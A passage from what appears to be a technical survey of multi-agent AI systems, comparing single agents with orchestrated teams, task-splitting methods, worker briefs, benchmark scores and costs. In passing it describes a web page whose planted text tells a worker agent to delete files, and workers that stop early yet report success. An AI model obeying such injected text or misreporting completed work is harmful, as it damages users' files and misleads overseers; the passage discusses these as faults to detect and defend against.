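I would not reject a team on the number of tools alone. Kim and colleagues also warn that teams do worse on tasks with many tools, because splitting a fixed budget leaves each agent too little to work out how to use them. The supporting term has a p-value of 0.002, which rises to 0.205 after the allowance for six benchmarks. The raw scores don't fit the warning either, since the builder-led team lost only 1.2% on Workbench, which has the most tools (16), but 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, which has two. Kim and colleagues attribute the Terminal-Bench loss to too few tools. They even recommend a decentralised team for tasks like Workbench, although a single agent scores 0.63 there. They also give two incompatible Workbench scores for the hybrid team, 0.21 and about 0.62.

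The overhead figures are more reliable, provided the reader remembers that they measure extra turns. The builder-led team's overhead is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%, compared with 58% for the independent team, 263% for the decentralised team and 515% for the hybrid. The hybrid team's extra turns did not improve its results: it succeeded on 45.2% of tasks, and the plain builder-led team on 46.3%. In the traces, coordination failures such as misread messages or conflicting assignments made up 12.4% of the hybrid's errors and 1.8% of the builder-led team's. This is a reason to leave out direct talk between workers until a task clearly needs it.

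Larger teams take even more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to teams of up to four agents and extrapolated that a team of ten would need about 157 turns. Such curves may not fit a hierarchy in which workers never talk to one another, and companies do sell much larger teams. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that Kimi's Agent Swarm can use up to 300 sub-agents, and that Anthropic's documentation warns of diminishing returns beyond a handful of teammates.

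People often quote the result that errors multiply 17.2 times in a team without a builder and 4.4 times in a team with one. These figures come from an analysis of tokens in the traces and estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failed tasks, since the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks and no team could fail 17 times as often. Counting failed tasks instead, Kim and colleagues put the factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates imply failure ratios of 1.18 for independent agents (0.630 / 0.534) and 1.01 for the builder-led team.

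In the regression, the trace measure had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools. Its effect in combination with the single agent's score was significant, and Kim and colleagues emphasize this result in the published version because it remains significant after the allowance for six benchmarks. But they assigned one value of the measure to each arrangement, so the 260 configurations contain only five different values, and any other difference between the arrangements could explain the result. The comparison does suggest that a builder that checks results is safer than a step that merely joins them, but it doesn't show how many errors the builder will catch.

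### Whether the rule holds for newer models

Kim and colleagues tested their equation on three models outside the original set, using only BrowseComp-Plus. A builder-led team raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.45 to 0.48, Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.36 to 0.44 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.34 to 0.48. All three models started at or below the threshold, so the gains fit the rule. But the hybrid team was not the best for any of them, although the equation predicted it would be best for all three.

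The most direct outside test goes against the rule at the low end. In October 2026, Yang and Shi published a test using about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In their team, a builder talked to the customer, one worker operated the database and another advised on company policy. The team's token limit was four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation. Of the 13 pairings of a model and a company that passed their basic checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. The rule predicted that the team would do better in two of these pairings, but it scored 19.3% against the single agent's 32.7% in one and 12.0% against 34.0% in the other. With no token limit, the team matched the single agent in one of those two pairings, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

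However, this team was seriously handicapped because its builder planned without seeing the definitions of the database worker's tools. As a result, 13% of the builder's orders to change the database named a tool that did not exist, and the worker carried out only a quarter of the orders exactly as issued. Yang and Shi wrote a fix that raised this share to 13 of 18 in a small trial, but they did not rerun the study with it. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this design but weaker evidence against teams in customer service. The setting is also sensitive to small choices, since changing the model that played the customer turned the tie into a ten-point gain for the team.

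Other work also suggests that strong agents gain little from a team. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) took a capable agent that builds machine-learning models and tested adding background workers, three copies running in parallel, and messages between the copies. None of these versions did significantly better than the plain agent, although the parallel copies had to share one machine. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, consistently failed to benefit from working in a team. A low score alone is therefore not a reason to build a team, because the agents have to be good enough to use one another's work.

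*SwarmBench* (2026) provides the main evidence in favour of teams. It gave a single agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 the same amount of money to spend as a team led by that model, and let it reason, reflect and revise until the money ran out. On one of four tasks, the extra money raised the single agent's score from 26.19 to 31.25, but the team scored 40.50. Audits that give the single agent and the team equal numbers of tokens, such as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, mostly favour the single agent, and a later section covers them. TeamBench, covered in the section on wrong verdicts, found that teams help where one agent does badly.

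Neither Kim and colleagues nor Yang and Shi tested the strongest models of late 2026, so 45% is not a measured limit for those models. But single agents certainly now score above 45% on more tasks. In Kim and colleagues' results for SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano alone fixed 5% of the faults and Gemini 3 Flash alone fixed 80%. A team designed for last year's model may no longer be useful by the time it is finished.

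### Questions to ask of a new task

1. *Which parts could proceed at the same time?* Write down the steps and what each one needs from the others. If every step needs the one before, use one agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends staying with one agent until there is a concrete phase of broad exploration in which separate contexts clearly beat searching in sequence.
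2. *How often does one agent succeed?* Run it on past cases with known answers. With 20 cases and a score near 45%, the margin of error is about 22 points either way, and with 100 cases it is about 10. A score well above half is a good reason to stop here.
3. *Why does it fail?* Read the failed transcripts. An agent that ran out of room or never opened a source may benefit from workers. An agent that misread the source will probably misread it again as a worker, since it is the same model.
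4. *Are there too many tools for one agent?* Try a library of skills first, meaning stored instructions that the agent loads when it needs them. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with such a library can come close to a team for far fewer tokens, until the skills become too many or too alike. If a team is still necessary, show the builder its workers' tools.
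5. *What is a right answer worth?* Expect a builder-led team to take about four times as many turns, and compare the extra cost with the value of the extra successes.

Suppose a town council wants agents to vet its suppliers. Each report draws on court records, company accounts and local news. Agents can work through these sources separately, and only the final judgement needs all three. The council tests one agent on 40 old cases and it gets 14 right, or 35%, give or take 15 points. In 17 of the 26 failures the agent never opened the court records, and in the other nine it misread the accounts. A team could plausibly fix some of the 17 failures but few of the nine.

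One agent costs €0.90 per report, so a team with 285% overhead would cost about €3.50 if every turn costs the same. If the team corrected ten of the 17, it would get 24 of 40 right, or 60%. Over 100 reports, it would produce 25 more correct ones for an extra €260, a little over €10 each. Redoing a bad report takes €25 worth of an official's time, so the team looks worthwhile.

But the failures also suggest a cheaper change, which is to tell the single agent to open all three sources and give it more steps to do so. If it then gets 20 of 40 reports right at €1.50 per report, the team's advantage shrinks to ten correct reports per hundred, for €200 more. Each extra correct report then costs €20, which is close enough to €25 that a slightly worse team or a slightly better future model would reverse the decision.

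## Splitting the task

To split a task among a team, a builder has to decide what the subtasks are, which ones need results from others, and when to write each one. Designs differ most in the timing. Subtasks written before any work starts rely on guesses about what earlier subtasks will find, but a builder that waits for every result before writing the next subtask can't run any of them in parallel.

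### Three ways to plan

One way to split a task is to write the full plan before any work starts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, describe a framework for personal agents in which a model writes out the subtasks and the links between them, and an ordinary scheduling program then runs them. They argue that this makes a run easier to follow and confines a fault to the subtask where it occurred. A person can also read the plan before paying to run it, and the scheduler needs no model calls of its own.

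The builder can instead choose one subtask at a time, after reading the previous result. Captain Agent works this way because its builder can convene only one group per reply. The builder can then base each brief on earlier findings. However, even independent subtasks have to run one after another, and the builder has to keep track of the goal as the history grows.

Finally, the builder can split recursively, dividing the task into a few large parts and dividing each part again until it is small enough to hand over. No single agent needs the whole plan in detail, which makes very large jobs possible, but each extra level adds a summary that may leave something out. The builder can write the whole tree at the start or extend it as results arrive.

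### Which subtasks can run at the same time

A dependency graph has one node for each subtask and an arrow from u to v wherever v needs u's result. The arrows must not form a loop, or none of the subtasks in it could start. A subtask is ready when every subtask with an arrow into it has finished, and all ready subtasks can run at the same time.

Suppose the council with the 40 diesel buses now wants to know how long electric ones would take to pay for themselves.

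| Subtask | Needs | Minutes | Earliest start | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Running cost of diesel buses | – | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B. Running cost of electric buses, summer and winter | – | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C. Choice of an electric model, with its price | – | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| D. Cost of chargers for that model | C | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| E. Yearly saving | A, B | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| F. Payback period | C, D, E | 5 | 30 | 35 |

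One agent would take 70 minutes to work through the list. Three workers would take 35 minutes, the length of the longest chain (C, D, F), so neither a fourth worker nor a faster search for B would save more time.

The job takes 35 minutes only if D starts as soon as C finishes. Many systems run subtasks in waves and start nothing new until the whole wave is done. In such a system, D would wait for B until minute 20, and the job would take 45 minutes.

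D also shows how a plan written in advance can go wrong. If the builder asks for the price of chargers at the depot, and the bus chosen in C charges at its stops instead, D will produce a price for the wrong chargers. Waiting for C's result before writing the request would have avoided this, and would not have delayed D, which had to wait for C anyway. It is sensible to plan independent subtasks such as A and B immediately, and to leave the details of a dependent subtask until its inputs arrive.

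### HTN-Orchestrate, step by step

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule inside a tree. It is named after the hierarchical task network, a structure that planning researchers described in the 1990s. Arrows from parent to child show how a task breaks down, and arrows between siblings show which results each one needs from the others. The system has two levels of builder. A Planner manages the tree, and each leaf that is ready for work gets its own Orchestrator.

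One test question asks for the year in which a radio station first broadcast. The clues lead from a 1993 role-playing game supplement to one of its authors, a 2015 children's book, and the author's father, who had a radio programme.

The top builder begins with the question as the root of the tree. It marks a ready task for direct execution if the remaining work is one coherent investigation, and splits it if at least two distinct lines of work would gain from running separately. For each child, it writes an objective of at most 1,000 characters, lists the siblings the child depends on, and specifies whether to plan the child further once those siblings finish. The system then checks that the children cover the parent's task and that the dependencies contain no loop. A task can have at most four children and the tree can have at most two levels below the root, so it has at most 16 leaves.

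In the radio question, the first investigation identifies the supplement, *Creative Campaigning*, and its four authors. The builder waits for these names before writing the next part, which checks which of the four wrote a children's book in 2015. This leads to Jonathan Tweet, his father Roald, the station WVIK and the year 1980. A version of the system that had to plan everything in advance didn't have the names, so it planned a separate search for children's authors with role-playing credits and a subtask to compare the two lists. It also reached 1980, but with 20 workers instead of 15.

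When no ready task needs further planning, all the ready leaves start together as one wave. Each leaf's builder receives the original question, the leaf's objective, the descriptions of the tasks above it, and summaries of the results it depends on. These summaries can be at most 6,000 characters each and 24,000 in total. The leaf's builder then makes up to twelve decisions, choosing each time from three options:

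- *Dispatch.* It sends out workers, with at most three active at once, if the reports so far do not fully and verifiably answer the leaf's task. Once it has a candidate answer, it sends a reviewer to confirm it with independent searches.
- *Wait.* It does this if a worker is still busy and the reports reveal no separate gap for another worker to fill.
- *Finish.* It does this if the reports contain a complete answer that a reviewer has confirmed, or if no new route to evidence remains. In the latter case, it returns its best candidate and a list of what is missing.

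A parent task combines its children's results only after all of them have finished. Each result is labeled resolved or unresolved, and the leaves that depend on it start either way. An unresolved leaf therefore cannot block the tree, but later leaves may have to build on an incomplete result. If the whole tree fails, the top builder can replace it once (see the section on changing the team).

### How much the tree helped

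Deng and colleagues compared their system with two single agents and with a plain team, in which one builder splits the work as it goes and keeps no written tree. All four systems ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with public weights. The first benchmark, BrowseComp, has questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. The other four benchmarks have science problems that the agents had to solve without web access. The figures are percentages.

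| Benchmark | Questions | Single agent | Single agent, DeepSeek's own program | Plain team | HTN-Orchestrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 73.93 | 80.33 | 87.28 | 89.73 |
| FrontierScience-Research | 60 | 25.00 | 31.67 | 40.00 | 43.33 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 100 | 74.00 | 76.00 | 75.00 | 79.00 |
| SUPERChem | 256 | 65.23 | 66.80 | 68.75 | 73.44 |
| PRL-Bench | 100 | 36.13 | 39.89 | 35.81 | 46.00 |

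HTN-Orchestrate came first on all five benchmarks, but on BrowseComp most of its gain over a single agent came from using a team. The plain single agent answered 936 questions correctly, the plain team 1,105 and HTN-Orchestrate 1,136, so the tree and its second level of builders account for 31 of the 200 extra correct answers. On FrontierScience-Research, HTN-Orchestrate solved two more problems than the plain team. The best evidence for an explicit tree comes from PRL-Bench, a set of physics research problems, where the plain team did no better than a single agent and HTN-Orchestrate scored ten points more than either.

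The systems in this comparison did not have equal budgets. On a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, HTN-Orchestrate launched an average of 23 workers per question, each with up to 70 turns, though its workers ran at a lower reasoning setting than the baselines. Each system attempted each question once. Several of the researchers worked at Apodex, which makes the plain team.

Deng and colleagues then removed one feature at a time and reran the sample of 200.

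| Version | Right, of 200 | Workers per question | Median minutes | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 184 | 23.2 | 25.2 | 58.0 |
| Writes the whole tree before any work | 181 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 67.7 |
| Puts a single worker on each leaf | 179 | 6.1 | 17.7 | 28.5 |
| Never rebuilds the tree | 179 | 19.0 | 28.2 | 46.5 |

The second row directly tests planning first against planning as you go. The two versions differed on only 13 questions, and the full system did better on eight of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that planning as you go gives better answers. It had little chance of showing this, because the builder split a task after seeing the results it depended on in only 57 of the 200 questions, and workers in the plan-first version could also read earlier results before they started. The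 savings in time and workers are more plausible, since a worker with four names to check has less to do than one that has to search for candidates.

The third row matters more in practice. With one worker per leaf and no second level of builders, the system answered five fewer questions correctly, a difference that could also be due to chance, but it used about a quarter as many workers and half the average time. An organisation that pays for its own tokens should probably start with this version and add teams inside the leaves only if it needs the last few points.

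The system also launched more workers on the questions it got wrong, averaging 47.5 on each of those 16 questions and 21 on each of the others, although the final trees were about the same size. A sudden rise in the number of workers is therefore a useful warning that a split isn't working.

### HALO's three tiers

*HALO* (Hou, Tang and Wang, 2025) plans one subtask at a time. Four agents first rewrite the request into a more structured prompt. At the top level, a builder agent reads this prompt and the history of finished subtasks, then writes the next subtask or stops. At the middle level, role-design agents write a system message for each specialist the subtask needs. At the bottom level, the specialists do the work. Their turns form a search tree, and the system scores each output to choose which branch to extend.

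Deng and colleagues also put two levels above the workers, but they use the middle level differently. In HTN-Orchestrate, a leaf's builder reads reports and decides whether to continue, whereas HALO's middle level only creates specialists. HALO also has no dependency graph, so it cannot run two independent subtasks in parallel.

HALO stops early if at least 66% of the finished subtasks give the same answer. This rule makes sense only if the subtasks are repeated attempts at one question. When they cover different parts of a task, such as finding the diesel cost and the price of a charger, their answers have no reason to match, and a match wouldn't mean that the council had its answer.

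With GPT-4o as the model, HALO scored 95.2% on programming, 81.6% on general knowledge and 58.9% on mathematics, compared with 69.1%, 57.6% and 29.2% for a single agent. Splitting the task probably accounts for only part of these gains, because they also include the effects of the rewritten prompt and the search, and the baseline is weak. In Song and colleagues' tests, an older GPT-4 model with one plain prompt did better than this baseline on the same programming problems.

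### How laboratories split work in their products

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), the most detailed account from a laboratory, describes a builder that plans a search, saves the plan outside its context window, starts three to five workers in parallel and decides from their findings whether to send more. With Claude Opus 4 as the builder and the cheaper Sonnet 4 as the workers, the team outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked to find every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided the list among its workers and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

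Anthropic attributes the advantage mainly to the team's use of more tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp results, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. It estimates that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses almost four times as many as a single agent. The time taken fell by up to 90% on complex queries, partly because each worker also made several tool calls at once.

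Early versions of Anthropic's system started as many as 50 workers for simple queries. To fix this, Anthropic put fixed amounts in the builder's instructions: one agent with three to ten tool calls for finding a fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research. At the time, the builder worked in waves, so one slow search could hold up everything else.

Laboratories published much smaller gains in 2026, measured in points, because single agents had become much stronger. R&D World (2026) reproduces BrowseComp scores from Anthropic's June system card. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch page for that model, compares one agent with "ultra", a setting that coordinates four agents by default.

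| Measured by | Model | Benchmark | One agent | Team | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | BrowseComp | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | BrowseComp | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | SEC-Bench Pro (security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

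Each agent working alone here scored far above 45%, and every team still did better, contrary to the threshold Kim and colleagues proposed. But OpenAI states that ultra uses more tokens, so its rows don't show whether one agent with the same budget would have done as well. OpenAI also reports faster results, but it estimated the times by simulation and warns that real times may differ substantially.

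A team can also save money. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's own BrowseComp performance at 46% of the cost. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a post by a company that sells an orchestration kit, gives the underlying figures as 86.8% at $18.53 per problem for the team and 90.8% at $40.56 for Fable 5 alone. The post also reports a result from Lance Martin, an Anthropic engineer, on easier questions that needed about 0.37 million tokens of reading instead of 31 million. On those questions, the same kind of team cost 60% more than Fable 5 alone and did no better.

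For the largest jobs, the builder writes its plan as a program. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, from May 2026, describes scripts that Claude writes to direct tens to hundreds of workers in one session. Because the script contains the plan, the builder doesn't have to keep it in its context.

Anthropic's main example is Bun, a large program that Jarred Sumner used these scripts to translate from the programming language Zig into Rust. One script first worked out how long each piece of data must stay in memory, which Rust requires a programmer to specify. A second had hundreds of agents translate the files in parallel, with two reviewers on each file, and a loop then fixed errors until the build and the tests ran clean. The scripts produced about 750,000 lines in eleven days, with 99.8% of the existing tests passing. The job was unusually easy to split because every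 new file had an old one to match, the tests defined success, and the decision that affected all the files was made first. Anthropic gives no token count or single-agent comparison for this job, and warns that such scripts use substantially more tokens than a normal session.

### Faults that a log reveals

When subtasks overlap, the same searches or web pages appear in several workers' transcripts. Workers in Anthropic's research system were once given the instruction "research the semiconductor shortage". One investigated the 2021 car industry chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Claude Fast recommends dividing the work by source instead of by question where possible, so that two workers have no reason to open the same document. Some duplication is deliberate, as when several agents attempt one problem and a judge picks the best answer.

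Some subtasks are too small to hand over because the brief and the report are longer than the work itself, as with the worker that checked the inventory in the Minecraft task. Claude Fast calculates that a 2,000-token brief and a 2,000-token report cost about $0.156 at standard prices, with Fable 5 as the builder and Sonnet 5 as the worker. Each million tokens that the worker reads in the builder's place saves $7, so the handover pays for itself after about 22,000 tokens. The true break-even point is higher, because this leaves out the builder's reasoning about what to delegate. If both run on the same model, there is no saving per token, and the handover is worthwhile only if it saves time or leaves the builder with a cleaner context window.

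The builder may do the analysis in its own transcript and brief workers only to confirm or format it. Zhu and colleagues call this pseudo-orchestration.

If a brief lacks completion criteria, a worker may stop early and report success. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives the example of a security review that covers 35 of 50 items. Comparing the number of items in the brief with the number in the report reveals this problem. A worker may also never stop, and its log fills with rephrased searches for a source that doesn't exist. When nobody knows the number of items in advance, Anthropic suggests sending out workers until a round brings no new findings.

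When a task is split, a condition in the user's request may be left out of every brief. Anthropic warns that each summary of a long history loses detail, and that prohibitions and rare cases are among the details lost. A worker that sees only its own brief cannot notice the omission, and a reviewer that checks the answer against that brief will approve it. Listing the conditions in the original request and searching the briefs for each one will reveal what is missing. Deng and colleagues reduce the risk by giving every leaf's builder the original question.

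### A checklist for a good subtask

Anthropic's research system gives each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The other checks below follow from the faults above. The right-hand column shows all the checks applied to subtask B, the running cost of electric buses.

| Check | Subtask B |
|---|---|
| It has one objective | Find the electricity cost per kilometre of a full-size electric bus |
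| It can start with what the brief provides | It needs nothing from the other five subtasks |
| It has a boundary | Leave purchase prices and chargers to C and D |
| It names sources or tools | Use published results from city fleets, not manufacturers' brochures |
| Another agent could tell when it is complete | One summer and one winter figure, each from two fleets, or a statement of which is missing |
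| Its output fits the subtask that uses it | Euros per kilometre, the same unit as A, so that E can subtract them |
| It carries every condition that affects it | The council's routes are hilly, so prefer fleets in hilly towns |
| It is worth a handover | Several long reports to read, far more text than the brief and the answer |

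## Recruiting and equipping the workers

Once a subtask is well defined, the builder has to find an agent for it. The builder can choose from a fixed set of roles, search a library of stored agents, or write a new agent. The builder also has to decide what the agent knows at the start, which tools it can use and which model it runs on. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the choice of model can matter a great deal, while a job title such as "expert analyst" can make very little difference. There is less evidence on what the agent's brief should contain.

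### Three sources of workers

With a fixed set of roles, a designer writes roles such as a searcher, an analyst and a checker in advance, tests them on past cases, and lets the builder pick one by name. This takes the designer's time but needs no model calls for recruiting. The set fails when a subtask fits none of its roles. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) gives an example from speeding up code for graphics processors. A fixed team of a profiler, a hardware researcher, a planner and an implementer scored 0.31× on the performance measure, hardly better than one agent's 0.28×. A team that could change its roles during the work reached 0.74×. The fixed team had no role for passing findings between members or for challenging a claim that the code could get no faster. This was a single task, so the gap may differ on others.

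Recruiting from a library of agents takes a search and usually a model call each time. Captain Agent, for example, retrieves candidates, filters them and generates a new agent if none fits. Someone also has to maintain the library. Its weak point is that the search finds agents by their descriptions, which are no evidence that the agents do the job well.

Creating agents on demand needs no library of prebuilt agents and covers any subtask the builder can describe. However, the tokens used to write each worker are billed at the builder's rate, and each new worker is untested. If the builder misinterprets the subtask, the worker's instructions will contain the same error.

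### AOrchestra: a worker in four parts

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe a system that creates every worker on demand. They define a worker as a tuple, a list with a fixed number of slots:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

The slots hold the instruction, the context, the tools and the model. For subtask B in the bus example, the running cost of electric buses, a builder might fill them like this:

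| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Find the electricity cost per kilometre of a full-size electric bus, with summer and winter figures from two fleets |
| Context | The council's routes are hilly. An earlier worker used a summer trial without heating, so do not reuse that source |
| Tools | Web search and a page reader |
| Model | A cheap one, since most of the work is reading |

The builder can only delegate to a new worker or finish with an answer, so it can't search or open files itself. Workers run one after another, up to ten per task, and each can take up to 50 steps. When a worker stops, a separate model call reads its transcript and lists what the worker completed and what remains. The builder reads this list before it writes the next brief.

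One logged run shows how this works on a difficult question, which asked how many figures in a set of twelve Chinese zodiac animals, from a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, have a visible hand. In the first brief, the builder supplied catalogue numbers from memory, and the worker found that they belonged to unrelated works. The second brief ruled those numbers out and suggested others, which led to the right set. The fifth worker ran out of time, but it had found that the snake's sleeves cover its hands, and the builder copied this into the next brief. By the seventh attempt, the builder had a tentative answer of 11. It had more workers check the other animals, then correctly answered 11. The run took ten attempts and cost $3.06.

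### How much AOrchestra gained, and at what price

Ruan and colleagues compared AOrchestra with a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting (ReAct), two open coding agents (OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent) and Anthropic's Claude Code. The table lists AOrchestra's score first, then the best rival's, both in per cent. The rivals ran entirely on the model named at the top of the column.

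| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | 80.00 / 66.06 | 67.87 / 63.64 | 60.61 / 54.55 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 70 | 52.86 / 34.29 | 31.43 / 30.00 | 35.71 / 34.29 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 82.00 / 64.00 | 76.00 / 84.00 | 70.00 / 68.00 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra led by 14 to 19 points on every benchmark. The paper's text reports a lead of 64.29 points on Terminal-Bench, but its table shows 18.57 points, or 13 more tasks out of 70.

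With the other two models, AOrchestra's lead shrank to between one and six points, and on SWE-bench with DeepSeek, mini-SWE-agent fixed eight more faults than AOrchestra. The real lead with these models may be smaller still, because AOrchestra's builder always ran on Gemini 3 Flash, even when its workers and the rival systems ran only on DeepSeek.

The four slots also did less than the design suggests. In the prompts for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, the builder fills in an instruction, context and a model, but no tools, and in the main experiment it had only one model to choose from. The workers on those two benchmarks therefore differed only in their briefs. Since they had no special abilities, the gains must come from better briefs, clean context windows and repeated attempts. Repeated attempts probably explain a good part of the SWE-bench result. Mini-SWE-agent with Gemini solved 56%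 in one try, but 85% if a success in any of three tries counts, which is more than AOrchestra's 82% in one run. The 85% overstates what a user would get, because the user would have to know which try had succeeded. On GAIA, OpenHands reached only 72.73% even with three tries.

AOrchestra cost an average of $0.79 per GAIA question, compared with $0.07 for the simple agent, which got 49.09% right. Each additional correct answer therefore cost about $2.30. With DeepSeek workers, the averages were $0.14 and $0.027, and each additional correct answer cost about $0.53. Ruan and colleagues' cost table leaves out OpenHands, the strongest rival on GAIA, so it doesn't show how much AOrchestra's 14-point lead over OpenHands cost.

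### What to tell a worker

To test the context slot, Ruan and colleagues ran 50 GAIA questions and reported scores of 86% when workers got only the instruction, 84% when they got the builder's entire history, and 96% when they got a selection the builder made for them.

These averages don't match the paper's own scores by difficulty, which fit 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard questions. By that count, selected context got 46 questions right (92%), and each of the alternatives got 42 (84%). Even if selected context got every question right that an alternative did, chance alone would produce a four-to-nil split one time in eight. The result is plausible, but a four-question difference is too small to settle how much context a builder should pass on.

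In an ablation in *Learning What to Retain* (2026), accuracy fell when every agent could read the whole shared memory, and also when agents could write everything into it. Agents can also fail because they are told too little. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, the weakest role was the specialist that edits a company's knowledge base. This specialist often came late in a chain of handovers, after earlier agents had skipped the handover, given incomplete instructions or pointed to the wrong object. A worker that keeps failing may have been badly briefed, so its briefs are worth reading before it is replaced.

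A worker needs some information that is easy to overlook because it isn't a finding. Each Terminal-Bench worker in AOrchestra starts on a fresh copy of the computer, without the programs that the last worker installed, so its brief has to list the steps that worked, so that it can repeat them, and the steps that failed. Workers on GAIA and Terminal-Bench also see the original question, a safeguard that Deng and colleagues use too.

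A builder can avoid some of this summarising by resuming an earlier worker. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a builder that can either start a new worker with fresh advice or resume an earlier one with its exact context and a new allowance of turns. The resumed worker's context still includes its failed attempts, so resuming suits a worker that ran out of turns better than one that took a wrong approach.

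### Which tools to hand over

In *Herding CATs*, Agostino and D'Souza (2026) argue for giving each worker only the tools its role requires. They cite experiments in which the accuracy of tool calls fell from about 95% to 25% as the number of tools grew from one to eight. The fall can't be this steep for every model, since the single agents in Kim and colleagues' study completed 63% of office tasks with 16 tools. The security argument is stronger. If a web page contains text telling a worker to delete files, a written rule against deleting them may not stop it, but a worker without a file tool can't comply.

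A worker may also ignore a tool it has. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, gave a GPT-4o mini agent a search tool for planning a trip. When the instructions described the tool as optional, the agent never called it and produced no valid plan. When the instructions named the tool as the way to obtain prices, the agent used it and finished. The much newer Claude Opus 5 used the tool under both wordings, so the problem may mostly affect cheap models, which builders tend to pick as workers.

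### Teaching a small model to build

A small, cheap model might be good enough as the builder if the workers do the hard part, but the evidence for small models without extra training is discouraging. Agostino and D'Souza tested 22 models small enough to run on a personal computer. The models passed about 80% of tasks with files but only about 20% of tasks that required delegating to another agent. Retries added about three points.

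Ruan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, as the builder for Gemini 3 Flash workers, and the team answered 56.97% of GAIA questions correctly. They then trained Qwen3-8B further on about 2,000 runs that Gemini 3 Flash had directed as builder. The score rose to 68.48%, or 19 more questions, and the cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68. The trained builder made 56% more attempts, so it may have learned to persist as much as to delegate well. Its final score was close to that of OpenHands on Gemini (66.06%) and well below that of Gemini as its own builder.

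They also let a builder choose among several worker models by price and ability. This builder scored 72.12% at $0.70. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the builder's runs and rewrote its instructions over five rounds, which improved the result to 75.15% at $0.57. A builder that had to use Gemini 3 Flash for everything scored 80.00% at $0.79, so both versions that could choose models cost less but got at least eight fewer answers right.

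### DeOrch: planning first, choosing workers second

A builder that learns to choose among particular workers has to learn again when somebody replaces them. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, address this with DeOrch, which separates the plan from the choice of workers:

1. A planner, also built on Qwen3-8B, splits the task into a dependency graph without any information about the workers.
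2. A separate program, the matcher, gives the planner six numbers for each subtask. They describe how well the available workers could handle it, without identifying any of them.
3. The planner decides how to carry out each subtask. It can use one worker, combine several answers, hold a debate, have a judge pick an answer, or have others review a draft.
4. The matcher fills the places with actual workers.

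The matcher relies on test results where Captain Agent's search relies on descriptions. Every worker attempts the same set of probe tasks once, and the matcher records a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure. For a subtask s, each probe j gets a weight αⱼ(s) that is larger the more the probe resembles the subtask. Probes with many near-duplicates get less weight. If o stands for the recorded 1s and 0s, the suitability of worker w is

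û_w(s) = Σⱼ αⱼ(s) × o_{w,j}

Suppose three probes have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Worker X solved the first and third and scores 0.7. Worker Y solved the last two and scores 0.5, and worker Z solved only the first and also scores 0.5. If the subtask needs one worker, X gets it. If it needs two, Y joins X because Y, unlike Z, solved the probe that X failed. A new model can enter the pool by taking the probe tests, without retraining.

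Wu and Lu train the planner by trying several splits of each task and several ways of carrying out each split. If a split succeeds in most of these ways, the split gets the credit, and the few failures count only against the ways that failed. They tested the planner with six small open models as workers, on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, research questions, planning and tool use. They also adapted two earlier trained builders, Conductor and MAS-Orchestra, to the same workers.

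| System | Average score | Average with four new workers | Worker calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 39.2 | 40.8 | 1.00 |
| Independent team | 46.0 | 47.5 | 7.00 |
| Conductor | 44.0 | 40.9 | 6.16 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 49.1 | – | 5.63 |
| DeOrch | 51.5 | 50.2 | 5.35 |
| DeOrch's split, one worker per subtask | 50.4 | – | 1.68 |

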